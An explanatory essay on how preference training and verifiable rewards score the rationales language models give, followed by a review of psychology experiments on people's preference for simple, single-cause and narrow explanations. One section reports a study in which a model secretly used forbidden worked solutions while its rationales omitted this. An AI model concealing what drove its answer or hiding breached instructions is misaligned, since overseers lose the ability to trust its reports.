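# Human explanation preferences and the rationales that preference training rewards

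## How training on human preferences scores an explanation

Preference training is a stage in making a chatbot in which developers adjust a language model towards outputs that people, or a model imitating people, prefer. A language model writes text one fragment at a time, having learned from an enormous body of writing which fragment tends to come next. This first round of training gives the model knowledge and fluency but doesn't make it answer questions reliably, so developers gather judgments on its answers and train it again on those. Many of the answers contain a *rationale*, which means any explanation a model gives with or for its answer, whether before or after it. Psychologists have found that people favour some explanations for reasons other than accuracy, such as having a single cause or naming a purpose. If raters apply those tastes when they judge answers, preference training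 will reward rationales that match those tastes.

Suppose someone asks whether air moves faster over the top of an aeroplane wing than underneath it, and a model produces two responses that both answer yes. The first rationale is that the curved upper surface is longer, so the air on top must move faster to rejoin the air below at the back edge. The second is that the wing bends the oncoming air downwards, that air can follow a curved path over the top only if the pressure close to the surface is lower than the pressure further out, and that air speeds up as it flows into this region of low pressure. It also includes the point that the air on top reaches the back edge first, so two parcels of air that part at the front do not meet again. The first rationale is wrong because the parcels don't have to meet. The second is right, but longer and harder to follow. A rater with two minutes to spend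 and no background in aerodynamics might well choose the first, because it is tidy and its mistake is invisible to anyone who doesn't already know about it. A rationale's *appeal* is whatever makes people rate it highly apart from its accuracy.

### From a judgment to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard procedure. Developers first train the model on example questions with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. They then sample two or more responses to the same prompt and ask raters which is better. They use many of these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses with higher numbers. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which established this pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples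 for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final adjustment.

Raters often compare two responses on a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly record only which response won. The record leaves out the reason for the choice, so a rater who worked through the aerodynamics and a rater who liked the shorter paragraph contribute the same kind of record. Lambert points out that the chosen response may itself be wrong, since it only has to be better than the alternatives shown.

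To turn these records into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the short rationale about the wing scores 1.2 and the long one scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since exp(−0.8) is about 0.45 and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, the formula predicts that about 69 raters in 100 will pick the short one. Adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

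To fit the scores, developers reverse this calculation. They know which response won each comparison and look for scores that make those results as probable as possible, which means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual winner. In the example, this loss is 0.37 if the short rationale wins and 1.17 if the long one wins, so an upset changes the scores more than an expected result does. If 69 of 100 raters pick the short rationale, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 69/31, which is again 0.8. The gap therefore measures how often people choose one response over the other. Accuracy raises it to the extent that raters notice accuracy and care about it. Appeal raises it in the same way, and the gap doesn't show how much each contributed.

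### Three ways of using the scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want. The reward model normally gives one score to the whole response, so training can reinforce a bad rationale that accompanies a good answer.

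Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, in effect uses the language model as its own reward model instead of a separate one. It trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, raising the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one. It uses the same logistic formula as before, but replaces each score with the logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability under the language model and its probability when training began, multiplied by a constant.

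Best-of-N selection generates N responses to a prompt, scores them all with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It uses more computation for every question but needs no further training of the language model. The methods can also be combined. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, sampled ten responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and used the top and bottom ones as the chosen and rejected pair for DPO. In all of these methods, the scores determine which rationales the system produces, and heavy optimisation can turn a slight preference among raters into a consistent tendency of the model.

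### World accuracy and faithfulness

A rationale's *world accuracy* is whether what it says about its subject is true, and its *faithfulness* is whether it names what drove the model's answer. The short rationale about the wing lacks world accuracy, but it could still be faithful. A model may have learned the story about the longer upper surface from the many places that repeat it, and answered yes because of that story.

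An experiment by Ferreira and colleagues shows the reverse case. They gave a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, algebra problems along with a "math book" of solved examples. The book included the solution to the problem being asked, and the prompt told the model not to use the solutions. To test whether it did anyway, the researchers also ran the problems with that solution replaced by an unrelated one. Accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the real solution present, but the share of rationales that mentioned using the book differed by only 1.6 points. So in many cases the model must have used the solution while its rationale presented ordinary algebra. Each line of that algebra may be correct, yet the rationale leaves out what produced the answer.

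A reader who only wants to know about wings needs world accuracy and has little reason to care how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness matters to a reader who believes the answer is probably right because the model took these steps, or who wants to predict what the model will do when the question changes a little.

The two properties also differ in how well a rater can check them. A rater with time or the right training can check an explanation of how wings work. Reading a rationale carefully cannot establish whether the algebra produced the answer, though an occasional rationale may reveal that it did not by contradicting its own conclusion. Ferreira and colleagues needed a second run with an altered prompt, which a rater comparing two finished responses does not have. They note that a reward model has the same limitation, since it receives only the prompt and the response. The reward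 model they examined gave high scores to correct responses that did not mention the book and lower scores to correct responses that admitted using it. It is reasonable to penalize a breach of instructions, but this scoring penalizes only the breaches that are admitted.

### Where the judgments come from

Paid annotators supply much of the human data. They work through specialist firms under detailed written instructions and deliver comparisons in batches over several weeks. Lambert puts the cost of each comparison in 2026 at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten. Instructions can tell annotators to put truth ahead of polish, but it is less clear whether they do. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values.

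Users vote on responses while using a chatbot. It may show two responses and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a single response. The public site Arena lets visitors compare responses from anonymous models and allows a tie. Some companies train on such votes, and others use them only to compare models. Users know better than any annotator what they wanted from the answer, but a person who asks why air speeds up over a wing presumably doesn't know, and is therefore a poor judge of two rationales.

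The cheapest judge is another language model, which costs less than a cent per comparison. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model compares two responses against a written principle and picks the one that fits it better. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments are consistent but biased. The claim that human judgments have little bias is somewhat doubtful for rationales, because averaging over many raters reduces noise but doesn't remove a preference that most of them share. Lambert himself lists flattery and wordiness among the things that human raters tend to reward.

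AI judges' preferences also differ from people's. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or agreement with the user. They then compared the choices of reward models and AI judges with the majority view of three people. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, while the AI judges chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which have all since been superseded, so the exact figures may no longer hold. Still, the experiment shows that an AI judge's preference is weak evidence that people share it.

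### Answers that a program can check

Besides training on preferences, developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for questions whose answers a program can check. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 writes out its working and puts its final answer in a marked place. A program extracts that answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the program checks whether the code passes a set of tests. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, includes a long phase of RLVR and later combines verifiable rewards with reward models fitted to preferences. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) places human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards in one mathematical framework and finds that they differ mainly in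 what the reward represents. A reward based only on the outcome is given at the end, and every earlier step of the working gets zero.

This removes the rater's taste from the scoring of the answer, but it leaves the rationale unscored. Both responses about the wing give the answer "yes", so a program checking for "yes" would give them the same reward.

The same thing happens in practice. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used another language model to grade the reasoning in responses that had all reached the correct final answer. The reasoning was worse on problems that the model being trained had seldom solved before training, and it stayed poor as training went on. In one response, the model began with a sound analysis and made serious mistakes in enumerating the cases, but still reached the right answer.

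Correct answers are weak evidence of faithfulness too. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small open models on 40 puzzle tasks, rewarding only the final answer. They cut the model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how much its answer depended on the part they removed. If the answer is already settled after the first few words, the remaining reasoning did not produce it. In the main experiment, which used a 3-billion-parameter model, this dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended close to zero on 18. They also tested whether a second model could recover the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question, and this became harder on 17 tasks.

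Both measures did reliably improve where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Where both ended up very low, a model trained to answer directly, without reasoning, did about as well. The link between the rationale and the answer seems to weaken mainly on tasks that the model can do without a rationale. Yu and colleagues repaired much of the damage by adding their two measures to the reward, with no loss of accuracy.

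Another remedy is to score the rationale separately. *VeriLogic* (2026), a training scheme for logic problems, gives a model credit for correctly judging a statement to be true, but none for the proof if the proof fails. This requires proofs that a program can check. Lambert illustrates the difference between the two kinds of training with a request to explain opportunity cost. That explanation has no proof for a program to check, so its score still has to come from a judgment of how it reads.

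## Experiments on simple explanations

Psychologists have studied one source of appeal in detail, the preference for explanations that cite a single cause over those that cite several. This preference is hard to isolate because an explanation with fewer causes is often also more likely to be true. A person who attributes a fever and a cough to flu, rather than to two unrelated illnesses, may just be choosing the more probable explanation. An experiment can separate a preference for fewer causes from a judgment of probability by making the explanation with more causes more probable and testing whether people still reject it.

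### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, used an invented medical problem. Student participants played a doctor on the planet Zorg, which has 750 alien inhabitants. An alien named Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease always causes only sore minttels, and a Humel infection always causes only spots. Nothing else causes either symptom. The participants chose the most satisfying explanation. Because the diseases are fictional, participants couldn't rely on medical knowledge. Tritchet's syndrome alone and the combination of Morad's disease and a Humel infection both predict exactly the two symptoms Treda has, so these explanations don't differ in latent scope, which is the number of effects an explanation predicts that nobody has yet checked.

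When participants were not told how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome over the combination of the other two. This was sensible if they assumed that all three diseases were about equally rare. Of those who chose it, 39% explained that one disease was more likely than two.

Lombrozo then told 144 new participants how many aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 aliens have Tritchet's syndrome, 250 have Morad's disease and 220 have a Humel infection. Probability theory compares two explanations by multiplying two ratios. One is the ratio of their prior probabilities, meaning how common each is before anyone looks at the symptoms. The other is the ratio of their fit, meaning how probable each would make the symptoms. Here both explanations make the symptoms certain, so the ratio of fit is 1 and only the prior probabilities matter. If the diseases occur independently,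 the proportion of aliens with both Morad's disease and a Humel infection is

250/750 × 220/750 ≈ 0.098,

or about 73 aliens, compared with 50 who have Tritchet's syndrome. About five aliens should have all three diseases, so roughly 118 have Treda's symptoms. Of these, 62% have the pair and 42% have Tritchet's syndrome. A doctor who wants to be right as often as possible should diagnose the pair, but 61% of participants chose Tritchet's syndrome.

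Lombrozo used eight sets of numbers and showed each participant one. The single disease always affected 50 aliens, while the number with both of the other diseases varied. The table shows five of the sets. Its middle column gives the share of participants who would have chosen the single disease if the group had divided in proportion to the two probabilities, as people often do in experiments of this kind.

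| Aliens expected to have both other diseases | Single disease chosen, if choices matched the probabilities | Single disease chosen, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 56 | 47% | 89% |
| 73 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 33% | 67% |
| 504 | 9% | 39% |

Each row is based on only 18 people, which probably explains the small rise from 61% to 67%. Overall, fewer people chose the single disease as the pair became more common, so they took the probabilities into account. Lombrozo found that the choices fit a reasoner who weighs the probabilities correctly but starts with odds of about four to one in favour of the single disease (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). In the row with 100 aliens, this changes the odds in favour of the single disease from 1 to 2 to 2 to 1, which matches the observed 67%. The pair therefore had to be about four times as probable as the single disease before half the group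 would choose it. This figure describes the group and is not a threshold that each person applies, since 39% of participants chose the pair when it was only one and a half times as probable.

Weak arithmetic does not seem to explain the preference for the single disease. On a separate problem that required the same kind of multiplication, 69% of participants got the right answer, and those who did were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the pair. Participants apparently did not think of multiplying when they judged the explanations. When Lombrozo did the multiplication for them, by adding that about 73 aliens had both diseases, the share choosing the single disease fell from 61% to 17%. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one lowered the share only to 46%, a difference that could be due to chance.

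People who chose the single disease also tended to misremember how common it was. In another version, 108 participants watched slides of individual aliens testing positive or negative for each disease and never saw a total. The initial odds in favour of the single disease were lower here, at about two to one. After choosing an explanation, participants estimated what share of the population had each disease. The true figure for the single disease was about 7%. When the pair was twice as probable, people who chose the pair estimated 8% on average, while those who chose the single disease estimated 19%. When the pair was ten times as probable, the estimates were 10% and 29%, but these groups were so small that the second difference was not significant by itself. People who chose the single disease were no worse at estimating the other two diseases. Lombrozo concluded that the choice had probably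 distorted the memory. But because everyone chose before estimating, the experiment could not rule out that a faulty memory had led to the choice.

### Which causes count

Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, tested the direction of this effect and asked what people count when they prefer the simpler explanation. Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight. He may have developed insomnia and a poor appetite separately, or he may have depression, which caused both. *Node simplicity* counts every cause an explanation cites, so it favours the separate problems (two causes) over the depression explanation (three: depression, insomnia and poor appetite). *Root simplicity* counts only the causes that are themselves unexplained, so it favours the depression explanation (one) over the separate problems (two).

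In an alien version of this case, 83% of participants chose the explanation with the common cause. Other participants saw a chain, in which one disease can cause a second disease and the second causes both symptoms. Including the first disease in the explanation raises the number of causes from one to two, but the number of unexplained causes stays at one. In this version, 44% included it, close to an even split. If people were counting every cause, they should have left out the extra disease in both cases. The experiment had only 36 participants, but the larger ones that followed had similar results.

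People might also prefer a common cause because two diseases seem unlikely to occur together by coincidence. To address this, Pacer and Lombrozo showed 291 people a sample of 120 aliens, each marked with any diseases it had, so that participants could see how often each combination occurred. In the chain, participants' choices followed these frequencies. With the common cause, they behaved as if they started with a 69% probability for the root-simpler explanation. They chose it more often than the frequencies warranted only when the frequencies were even or favored the other explanation.

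Only 8% of participants' justifications for their choices mentioned simplicity. Of the eleven people who mentioned it in the common-cause version, eight were defending the explanation with separate causes. The explanations people call simple therefore seem to differ from the ones they tend to choose, and a survey asking raters whether they like simple explanations could easily miss the preference.

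To test whether committing to an explanation distorts memory, Pacer and Lombrozo had some participants choose an explanation before estimating the frequencies and others estimate first. When the frequencies did not favour the common cause, people who chose it overestimated the evidence for it more if they had chosen before estimating, so committing to an explanation does distort memory. When the frequencies did favour the common cause, the order made no difference.

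In each of these experiments, roughly half of the recruits failed comprehension checks, and Pacer and Lombrozo left them out of the main analysis. The results therefore describe people who read the problem closely, which a hurried rater may not do.

The preference was also stronger when the root cause produced its effects more reliably, even though the frequencies always favoured separate causes by two to one. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that a reliable root cause is useful to remember because it lets a person predict several effects and perhaps prevent them all at once. Chu and Tenenbaum modelled these experiments and showed that probability alone can account for one form of the bias.

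### When people prefer more causes

All these participants were choosing between rival diagnoses, but readers of an ordinary explanation usually have to judge a single text that offers some reasons. In this setting people can favour more causes. In one experiment, 235 people each rated one of 24 answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where users ask for plain explanations. The questions were about history, public health, law and social policy. Answers with more root causes received higher ratings (a correlation of 0.64), and so did longer answers (0.60). Some of this may be due to good writing. When the analysis controlled for how articulate the answers seemed, length no longer predicted the ratings and the link with the number of causes was no longer clearly significant (p = 0.08).

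A follow-up experiment with 90 people controlled the texts more tightly. For each of six questions, it used two short explanations that gave different mechanisms and a third that joined them. People rated the joined version above the average of its two parts on all six questions, but it clearly beat the better part on only three. The joined version was longer and more detailed, so the extra text may partly explain its higher ratings.

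Every added cause is one more thing that could be false, so the combined explanation cannot be more probable than either of its parts. But people who take each stated cause as given have no reason to discount the explanation for this, and another cause makes the outcome look more inevitable to them. One of the questions was why China's population was growing despite the one-child policy. One explanation cited a falling death rate, but the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began.

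Whether people prefer simpler explanations also depends on how the causes fit together. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, with 544 participants, found the strongest preference for simplicity in cases like Treda's, where one cause competes with two causes that each explain a separate effect. The preference was modest where two causes had to act together to produce one effect. Where either of two causes could produce the effect alone, people preferred the explanation that cited both. Many answers on Reddit seem closer to this last case, because they list several reasons that each favour the same outcome.

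Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, offer a reason why both preferences exist. They propose that people treat simplicity as a sign of high prior probability and complexity as a sign of good fit to the evidence. Suppose an aeroplane crashes, either because its landing system failed or because its wings and its engine both failed. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent, the landing system starts out 1,000 times as probable as the double failure. Now suppose that black smoke came out of the engine before the crash. If a landing-system failure would lead to a crash with smoke only once in 10,000 cases, and the double failure always would, the odds become

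1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,

so the double failure is now ten times as probable.

To test the proposal, Johnson and colleagues had people answer on a scale from −5 (the single disease) to 5 (the pair of diseases). When asked which a randomly chosen creature was more likely to have, people gave an average answer of −2.19. When asked whether a creature with the single disease or one with the pair was more likely to show both symptoms, the average was 1.41. In another study, the preference for the single disease weakened from −3.81 to between −2.5 and −3.0 when the diseases often, rather than always, caused their symptoms. Both explanations fit equally well given the numbers in the problem, so a correct calculation would not have produced this shift. Johnson and colleagues think that people use complexity as a sign of fit when fit is uncertain.

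People favoured single causes most for physical events, such as odd patterns in ultraviolet waves, and least for social events, such as good teamwork in a volleyball team. Even for social events, they leaned towards the single cause when choosing between rival explanations. Lim and Oppenheimer propose in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains.

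### Why people favour a single cause

Many of these results suggest that people use simplicity to estimate a probability they can't easily calculate. This would explain why the preference nearly disappeared when Lombrozo told people how many aliens had both diseases. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, tested this idea by asking 233 people to estimate the prior probability and the fit of each explanation themselves. As the idea predicts, people gave the single disease a higher prior probability. But even after the analysis controlled for both estimates, they rated the single disease about 28 points higher on a 100-point scale, whether they were judging how probable or how satisfying it was.

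In a second study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo made the calculation easier by supplying the numbers for prior probability and fit. This reduced the bias in judgments of probability, where the single disease's advantage fell to 13 points. Its advantage in satisfaction fell only to 24 points, which was not a significant drop. Appeal plausibly explains this advantage in satisfaction, since it remained even when people had the information they needed to judge the probability.

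In the same experiments, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's participants thought that the single disease fitted the symptoms better, with an average of 81% against 66% for the pair, whereas Johnson and colleagues' participants thought that the pair did. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to wording, which had led people to make different assumptions about whether the two symptoms tend to occur together. Whether people treat complexity as a sign of fit seems to depend a good deal on the wording of the problem.

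In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo propose instead that people neglect absent causes. Suppose a museum clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both faults, while worn gears would cause only the slowness and a winding malfunction only the skipping. Each problem is present in 80% of such clocks, independently of the others, and always has its effect. If a person considers only the causes that are present, the single cause is more probable, because the spring-plugs have a probability of 80% and the other two problems together have 80% × 80% = 64%. But if each explanation also includes the absence of any other problem, the single cause requires two absences, and its probability is 80% × 20% × 20% = 3.2%. The pair requires only one absence, so its probability is 80% × 80% × 20% = 12.8%, four times as high.

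The 982 participants in three studies tended to ignore the absences even when the explanations stated them, so they favoured the single cause where they should have favoured the pair. They did this less when the effect required the absence of a cause, or when the description presented the absence as a cause with its own effects.

Neglecting absent causes is probably a real source of error, but it cannot explain Lombrozo's original result. In the version worked through above, 73 aliens have the pair and 50 have Tritchet's syndrome if one ignores the other diseases. If one counts only aliens with no further disease, about 68 have the pair and 24 have Tritchet's syndrome. Someone who neglected absent causes would therefore still have chosen the pair, but most participants didn't.

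The recent preprint *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* poses a more basic challenge. It examines where in people's reasoning the bias arises. If simplicity is a sign of high prior probability, people should overestimate the prior probability of the single cause. Instead, their mathematical errors favoured the complex explanation. This is compatible with the finding that people give the single cause a higher prior. For example, someone who thinks that each disease affects 30% of aliens should estimate that 9% have both. If they say 20%, they still give the single disease the higher number, but their error favours the pair.

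A bias towards simplicity did sometimes appear when people estimated how probable each explanation was given the evidence. It disappeared when the researchers described the complex explanation more accessibly, and also after people had worked through several similar problems. In both cases the explanation had as many causes as before, so a preference for fewer causes cannot account for the change. The preprint concludes that people may be responding to how easy an explanation is to process. Two causes are usually harder to keep in mind than one, so the number of causes would seem to matter. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) similarly argues that people prefer simpler hypotheses only when these are also easier to process.

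This is a serious problem for the usual reading of the earlier experiments. Lombrozo's sentence about the 73 aliens may also have made the complex explanation easier to handle, since it replaced two numbers that people had to combine with one that they could compare directly. If ease is what matters, people may like a clearly written explanation with two causes as much as an explanation with one, which would change what we should expect preference training to reward.

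Ease of processing does not yet explain every result. In Pacer and Lombrozo's experiment, people preferred the explanation that named three diseases to the one that named two. The common cause may have tied the diseases into a story that was easier to follow, but without a separate measure of ease, one could say this about any explanation that people prefer. People also still preferred the single disease in Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's second study, which gave them one number for how common the pair was, as it did for the single disease. The bias that disappeared in the preprint was in estimates of probability, and Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that satisfaction is harder to shift. The preprint makes it doubtful that people care about the number of causes as such, but it is weaker evidence that raters, who judge whether they like an answer, would show no bias.

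### When a single cause is a good guess

Preferring a single cause to a pair is reasonable when the possible causes are rare, independent and about equally common, and both explanations account for the evidence equally well. If every cause has probability p, the single cause is p/p² = 1/p times as probable as the pair. The ratio is 1,000 to 1 for causes that occur once in 1,000 cases and 5 to 1 for causes that occur in 20% of cases. If each explanation also rules out every cause it doesn't name, the ratio is (1 − p)/p, so the single cause is more probable only when p is below one half.

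The preference misleads people when the single cause is much rarer than the others. Chronic fatigue syndrome would explain both tiredness and weight loss, but among people who sleep badly and eat little, insomnia and a poor appetite together may be more common. The preference also misleads people when the single cause doesn't explain all the evidence, just as the landing-system failure doesn't explain the smoke. A reader can notice this only if the explanation mentions the smoke or the reader already knows about it. An explanation that omits the evidence it can't account for will seem to fit perfectly, and someone who accepts it may then remember the evidence as more favourable than it was.

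## Experiments on broad explanations

In most of those experiments, the rival explanations covered the same symptoms but differed in how many causes they needed. Explanations also differ in *breadth*, the number of observed effects they cover. Philosophers of science have long treated breadth as a merit. Paul Thagard, for example, holds that a hypothesis that accounts for two pieces of evidence is better than an otherwise equal rival that accounts for only one.

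### Covering the known facts

In 1993, Read and Marcus-Newhall tested whether ordinary people prefer broad explanations. Participants read about Cheryl, who feels nauseous, has gained weight and is tired. A stomach virus would explain only the nausea, while pregnancy would explain all three symptoms. According to Lombrozo's 2016 review, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, participants who were told about only one symptom favoured the narrow explanation for it, such as the virus for the nausea, while those told about all three strongly favoured pregnancy.

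This doesn't establish that people value breadth for its own sake, because the three symptoms are also better evidence for pregnancy. Suppose a virus is ten times as common as pregnancy among women like Cheryl, both cause nausea equally often, and the other two symptoms are together 50 times as probable with pregnancy as with a virus. The three symptoms then take pregnancy from a tenth as probable as the virus to five times as probable, so someone who cared only about probability would switch too.

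Lombrozo reviews other findings that are harder to explain by probability. In one study, people rated a disease that accounted for three of a patient's symptoms as a better explanation than one that accounted for a single symptom, even though the researchers had stipulated that the patient had the disease. The extra symptoms could not make the disease more probable, since its presence was already certain.

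Breadth also affects how people learn. In another set of experiments, participants studied eight drawn figures, four called glorps and four called drents. Body shape, which was easy to notice, sorted six of the eight correctly, while foot shape sorted all eight. People who had to explain why each figure belonged to its group found the foot rule more often than people who described the figures, thought aloud or studied as they liked. In a later experiment, there was no broad rule and participants had to memorise the figures one by one. Those who were explaining learned more slowly and made more errors, apparently because they kept looking for a broad pattern.

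### Predicting effects that nobody has checked

People often have to judge an explanation when they know only some of the effects it predicts. Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, found that people then prefer explanations with less latent scope, meaning fewer unverified predictions, even though an explanation with more latent scope might turn out to cover more facts.

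Their participants had to work out which magic spell had struck a victim. In one problem, the spell Delimenta causes lumps and spots, Homorula causes lumps, spots and bumps, and nothing else causes any of these. Daryl has lumps, but nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps. Either spell would explain the lumps, but Delimenta predicts one unchecked effect and Homorula predicts two.

Thirty people typed the most satisfying explanation for four problems of this kind. They named the spell with narrower latent scope in 72% of their answers and the broader one in 7%, and the rest favoured neither. In four control problems, the victim had a symptom that only the broader spell could cause. People named the broader spell 95% of the time in these problems, so they evidently understood the task and did not just dislike spells with many effects.

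People may have taken "we don't know" to mean "no", so Khemlani and colleagues told a new group that the information came from a diagnostic spell that reveals only some of a victim's symptoms. This group still rated the narrower spell as more likely, at 0.76 against 0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3. Another group rated how likely the victim was to have the symptom that only the broader spell causes. Their average was 0.03, almost exactly the midpoint, so they were not assuming that the symptom was absent. A further group was told that the two spells were equally common and always had their effects, and when they had to choose one, they chose the narrower spell 80% of the time.

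The preference also appeared when 25 people diagnosed diseases from blood tests with some results still pending. Whether the disease with broader latent scope was half or twice as common as the other made no reliable difference, but a study this small could easily miss such an effect.

In a more natural version, 37 people explained odd events, such as George dyeing his hair black and then shaving his head. They chose narrow explanations (he disliked the colour, or he had lice) over broad ones (a mid-life crisis, or a fraternity initiation) 64% of the time. This is weak evidence by itself, because lice may make a shaved head more probable than a mid-life crisis does.

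### Why an unchecked prediction should not count

In one version of the blood-test problem, the two diseases are equally common. Of 1,000 patients, 40 have Vellereum, which always makes the level of alanine in the blood abnormal. Another 40 have Pythium, which always makes both alanine and valine abnormal. Nobody has both diseases, and nothing else affects either chemical. A patient has abnormal alanine, and the valine result has not arrived.

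Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of the prior probabilities by the ratio of fit, as in the alien diagnoses. The odds of Vellereum against Pythium are therefore

(40/1,000) / (40/1,000) × 1/1 = 1.

The ratio of fit is 1 because each disease makes the observed result, abnormal alanine, certain. Pythium's further prediction about valine does not affect the ratio, because the doctor has no valine result. Counting patients gives the same answer, since 40 of the 80 patients with abnormal alanine have each disease.

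An abnormal valine level would prove that the patient has Pythium, and a normal level would prove Vellereum. The two results are equally probable, so the pending test is no reason to favour either disease.

This reasoning holds only if the diseases are equally common. If Pythium were rarer, a doctor should favour Vellereum for that reason, not because of the missing result.

### Guessing the missing result

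In *Sense-making under ignorance*, Johnson, Rajeev-Kumar and Keil (2016) propose that people guess the missing evidence. According to this *inferred-evidence account*, someone who lacks the valine result considers how often valine is abnormal, concludes that it is probably normal, and counts this imagined result against Pythium.

The error comes from considering all 1,000 patients. Only 40 of them, or 4%, have abnormal valine. But a patient with abnormal alanine must be one of the 80 who have either disease, and 50% of those have abnormal valine. Johnson (2017) suggests in *Cognition as Sense-Making* that people fall back on the wider group because it takes effort to imagine only the cases in which one of the two explanations is true.

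If the account is right, the bias should shrink or reverse when the unchecked effect is common. Johnson, Rajeev-Kumar and Keil varied how common the effect was and found that people's preferences changed accordingly, both when diagnosing causes and when sorting things into categories. Tsukamura, Wakai and colleagues (2022), in *How does the latent scope bias occur?*, modelled people's own probability estimates and also found support for the account.

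One result with the magic spells fits the inferred-evidence account less well. One group put the unchecked symptom at the midpoint of the scale, so they were not guessing that it was absent, yet another group who saw the same kind of problem preferred the narrower spell. Khemlani and colleagues suggest a more direct trade-off, in which people credit an explanation for each predicted effect that is observed and penalise it for each one that is not. Each group had only about 30 people, so this is not strong evidence against the inferred-evidence account.

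### How strong is the bias?

In *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning* (2023), Stephan argues that much of the bias comes from how researchers pose the problem. He ran six experiments with 2,200 people. Two used a scenario from Sussman, Khemlani and Oppenheimer's *Latent scope bias in categorization* (2014), in which half of a tribe are hunters and half are spear fishermen. Both groups carry spears, but only the fishermen carry nets. You meet a man with a spear and don't know whether he has a net.

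When people had to choose, 80% said he was a hunter. When they answered on a scale whose midpoint was labelled "50:50 (both equally likely)", 24% leaned towards the hunter and 74% chose the midpoint.

Even those who leaned towards the hunter may have had a good reason. A net is about as easy to see as a spear, so if you see a spear but no net, there probably isn't one. Stephan therefore tried a version in which every member of the tribe wears a feathered headdress and only the fishermen have a golden molar. Nobody who used the scale now leaned towards the hunter, but 93% of those who had to choose still picked him. Some of them gave their own reasons, such as that fishermen would be out on the water.

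The wording of the question mattered too. In a problem about harmful gene mutations, 22% preferred the narrower explanation when Stephan asked which was "most satisfying", compared with 11% when he asked which was "most probable". Some people took "most satisfying" to be about the patient's welfare and wrote that one abnormality would be better than two. In another study, a coffee stain hid the blood result, so people had no reason to think it was normal. There, 12% preferred the narrower explanation, compared with 29% when the problem did not say why the result was missing.

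Some of Stephan's participants did make the mistake that the inferred-evidence account describes. In his last experiment, participants saw a photograph of a duck with either its feet or its head under water and judged which mutation it had. Of these participants, 5.7% chose the narrower explanation, as did 12.1% of those who had learned that the hidden feature was rare.

Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024) replied in *The latent scope bias* that the bias is robust. They listed 44 studies, including Stephan's, most of which found a preference for narrower latent scope. Many of the 44 used scales instead of a forced choice. They also ran two new studies in which people wrote freely about a patient with some confirmed and some unconfirmed symptoms. The table shows the new results beside Stephan's, but the new figures are shares of answers, while Stephan's are shares of people.

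| Study and task | Narrower | Broader | Tie or no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan, hunter or fisherman with a net, forced choice | 80% | 20% | not offered |
| Same scenario, scale with a midpoint | 24% | 2% | 74% |
| Stephan, mutations, "most satisfying", scale | 22% | 9% | 69% |
| Same scenario, "most probable", scale | 11% | 6% | 83% |
| Khemlani and colleagues, "most satisfying", written answer | 55% | 8% | 37% |
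| Same kind of problem, "most likely", written answer | 62% | 6% | 32% |

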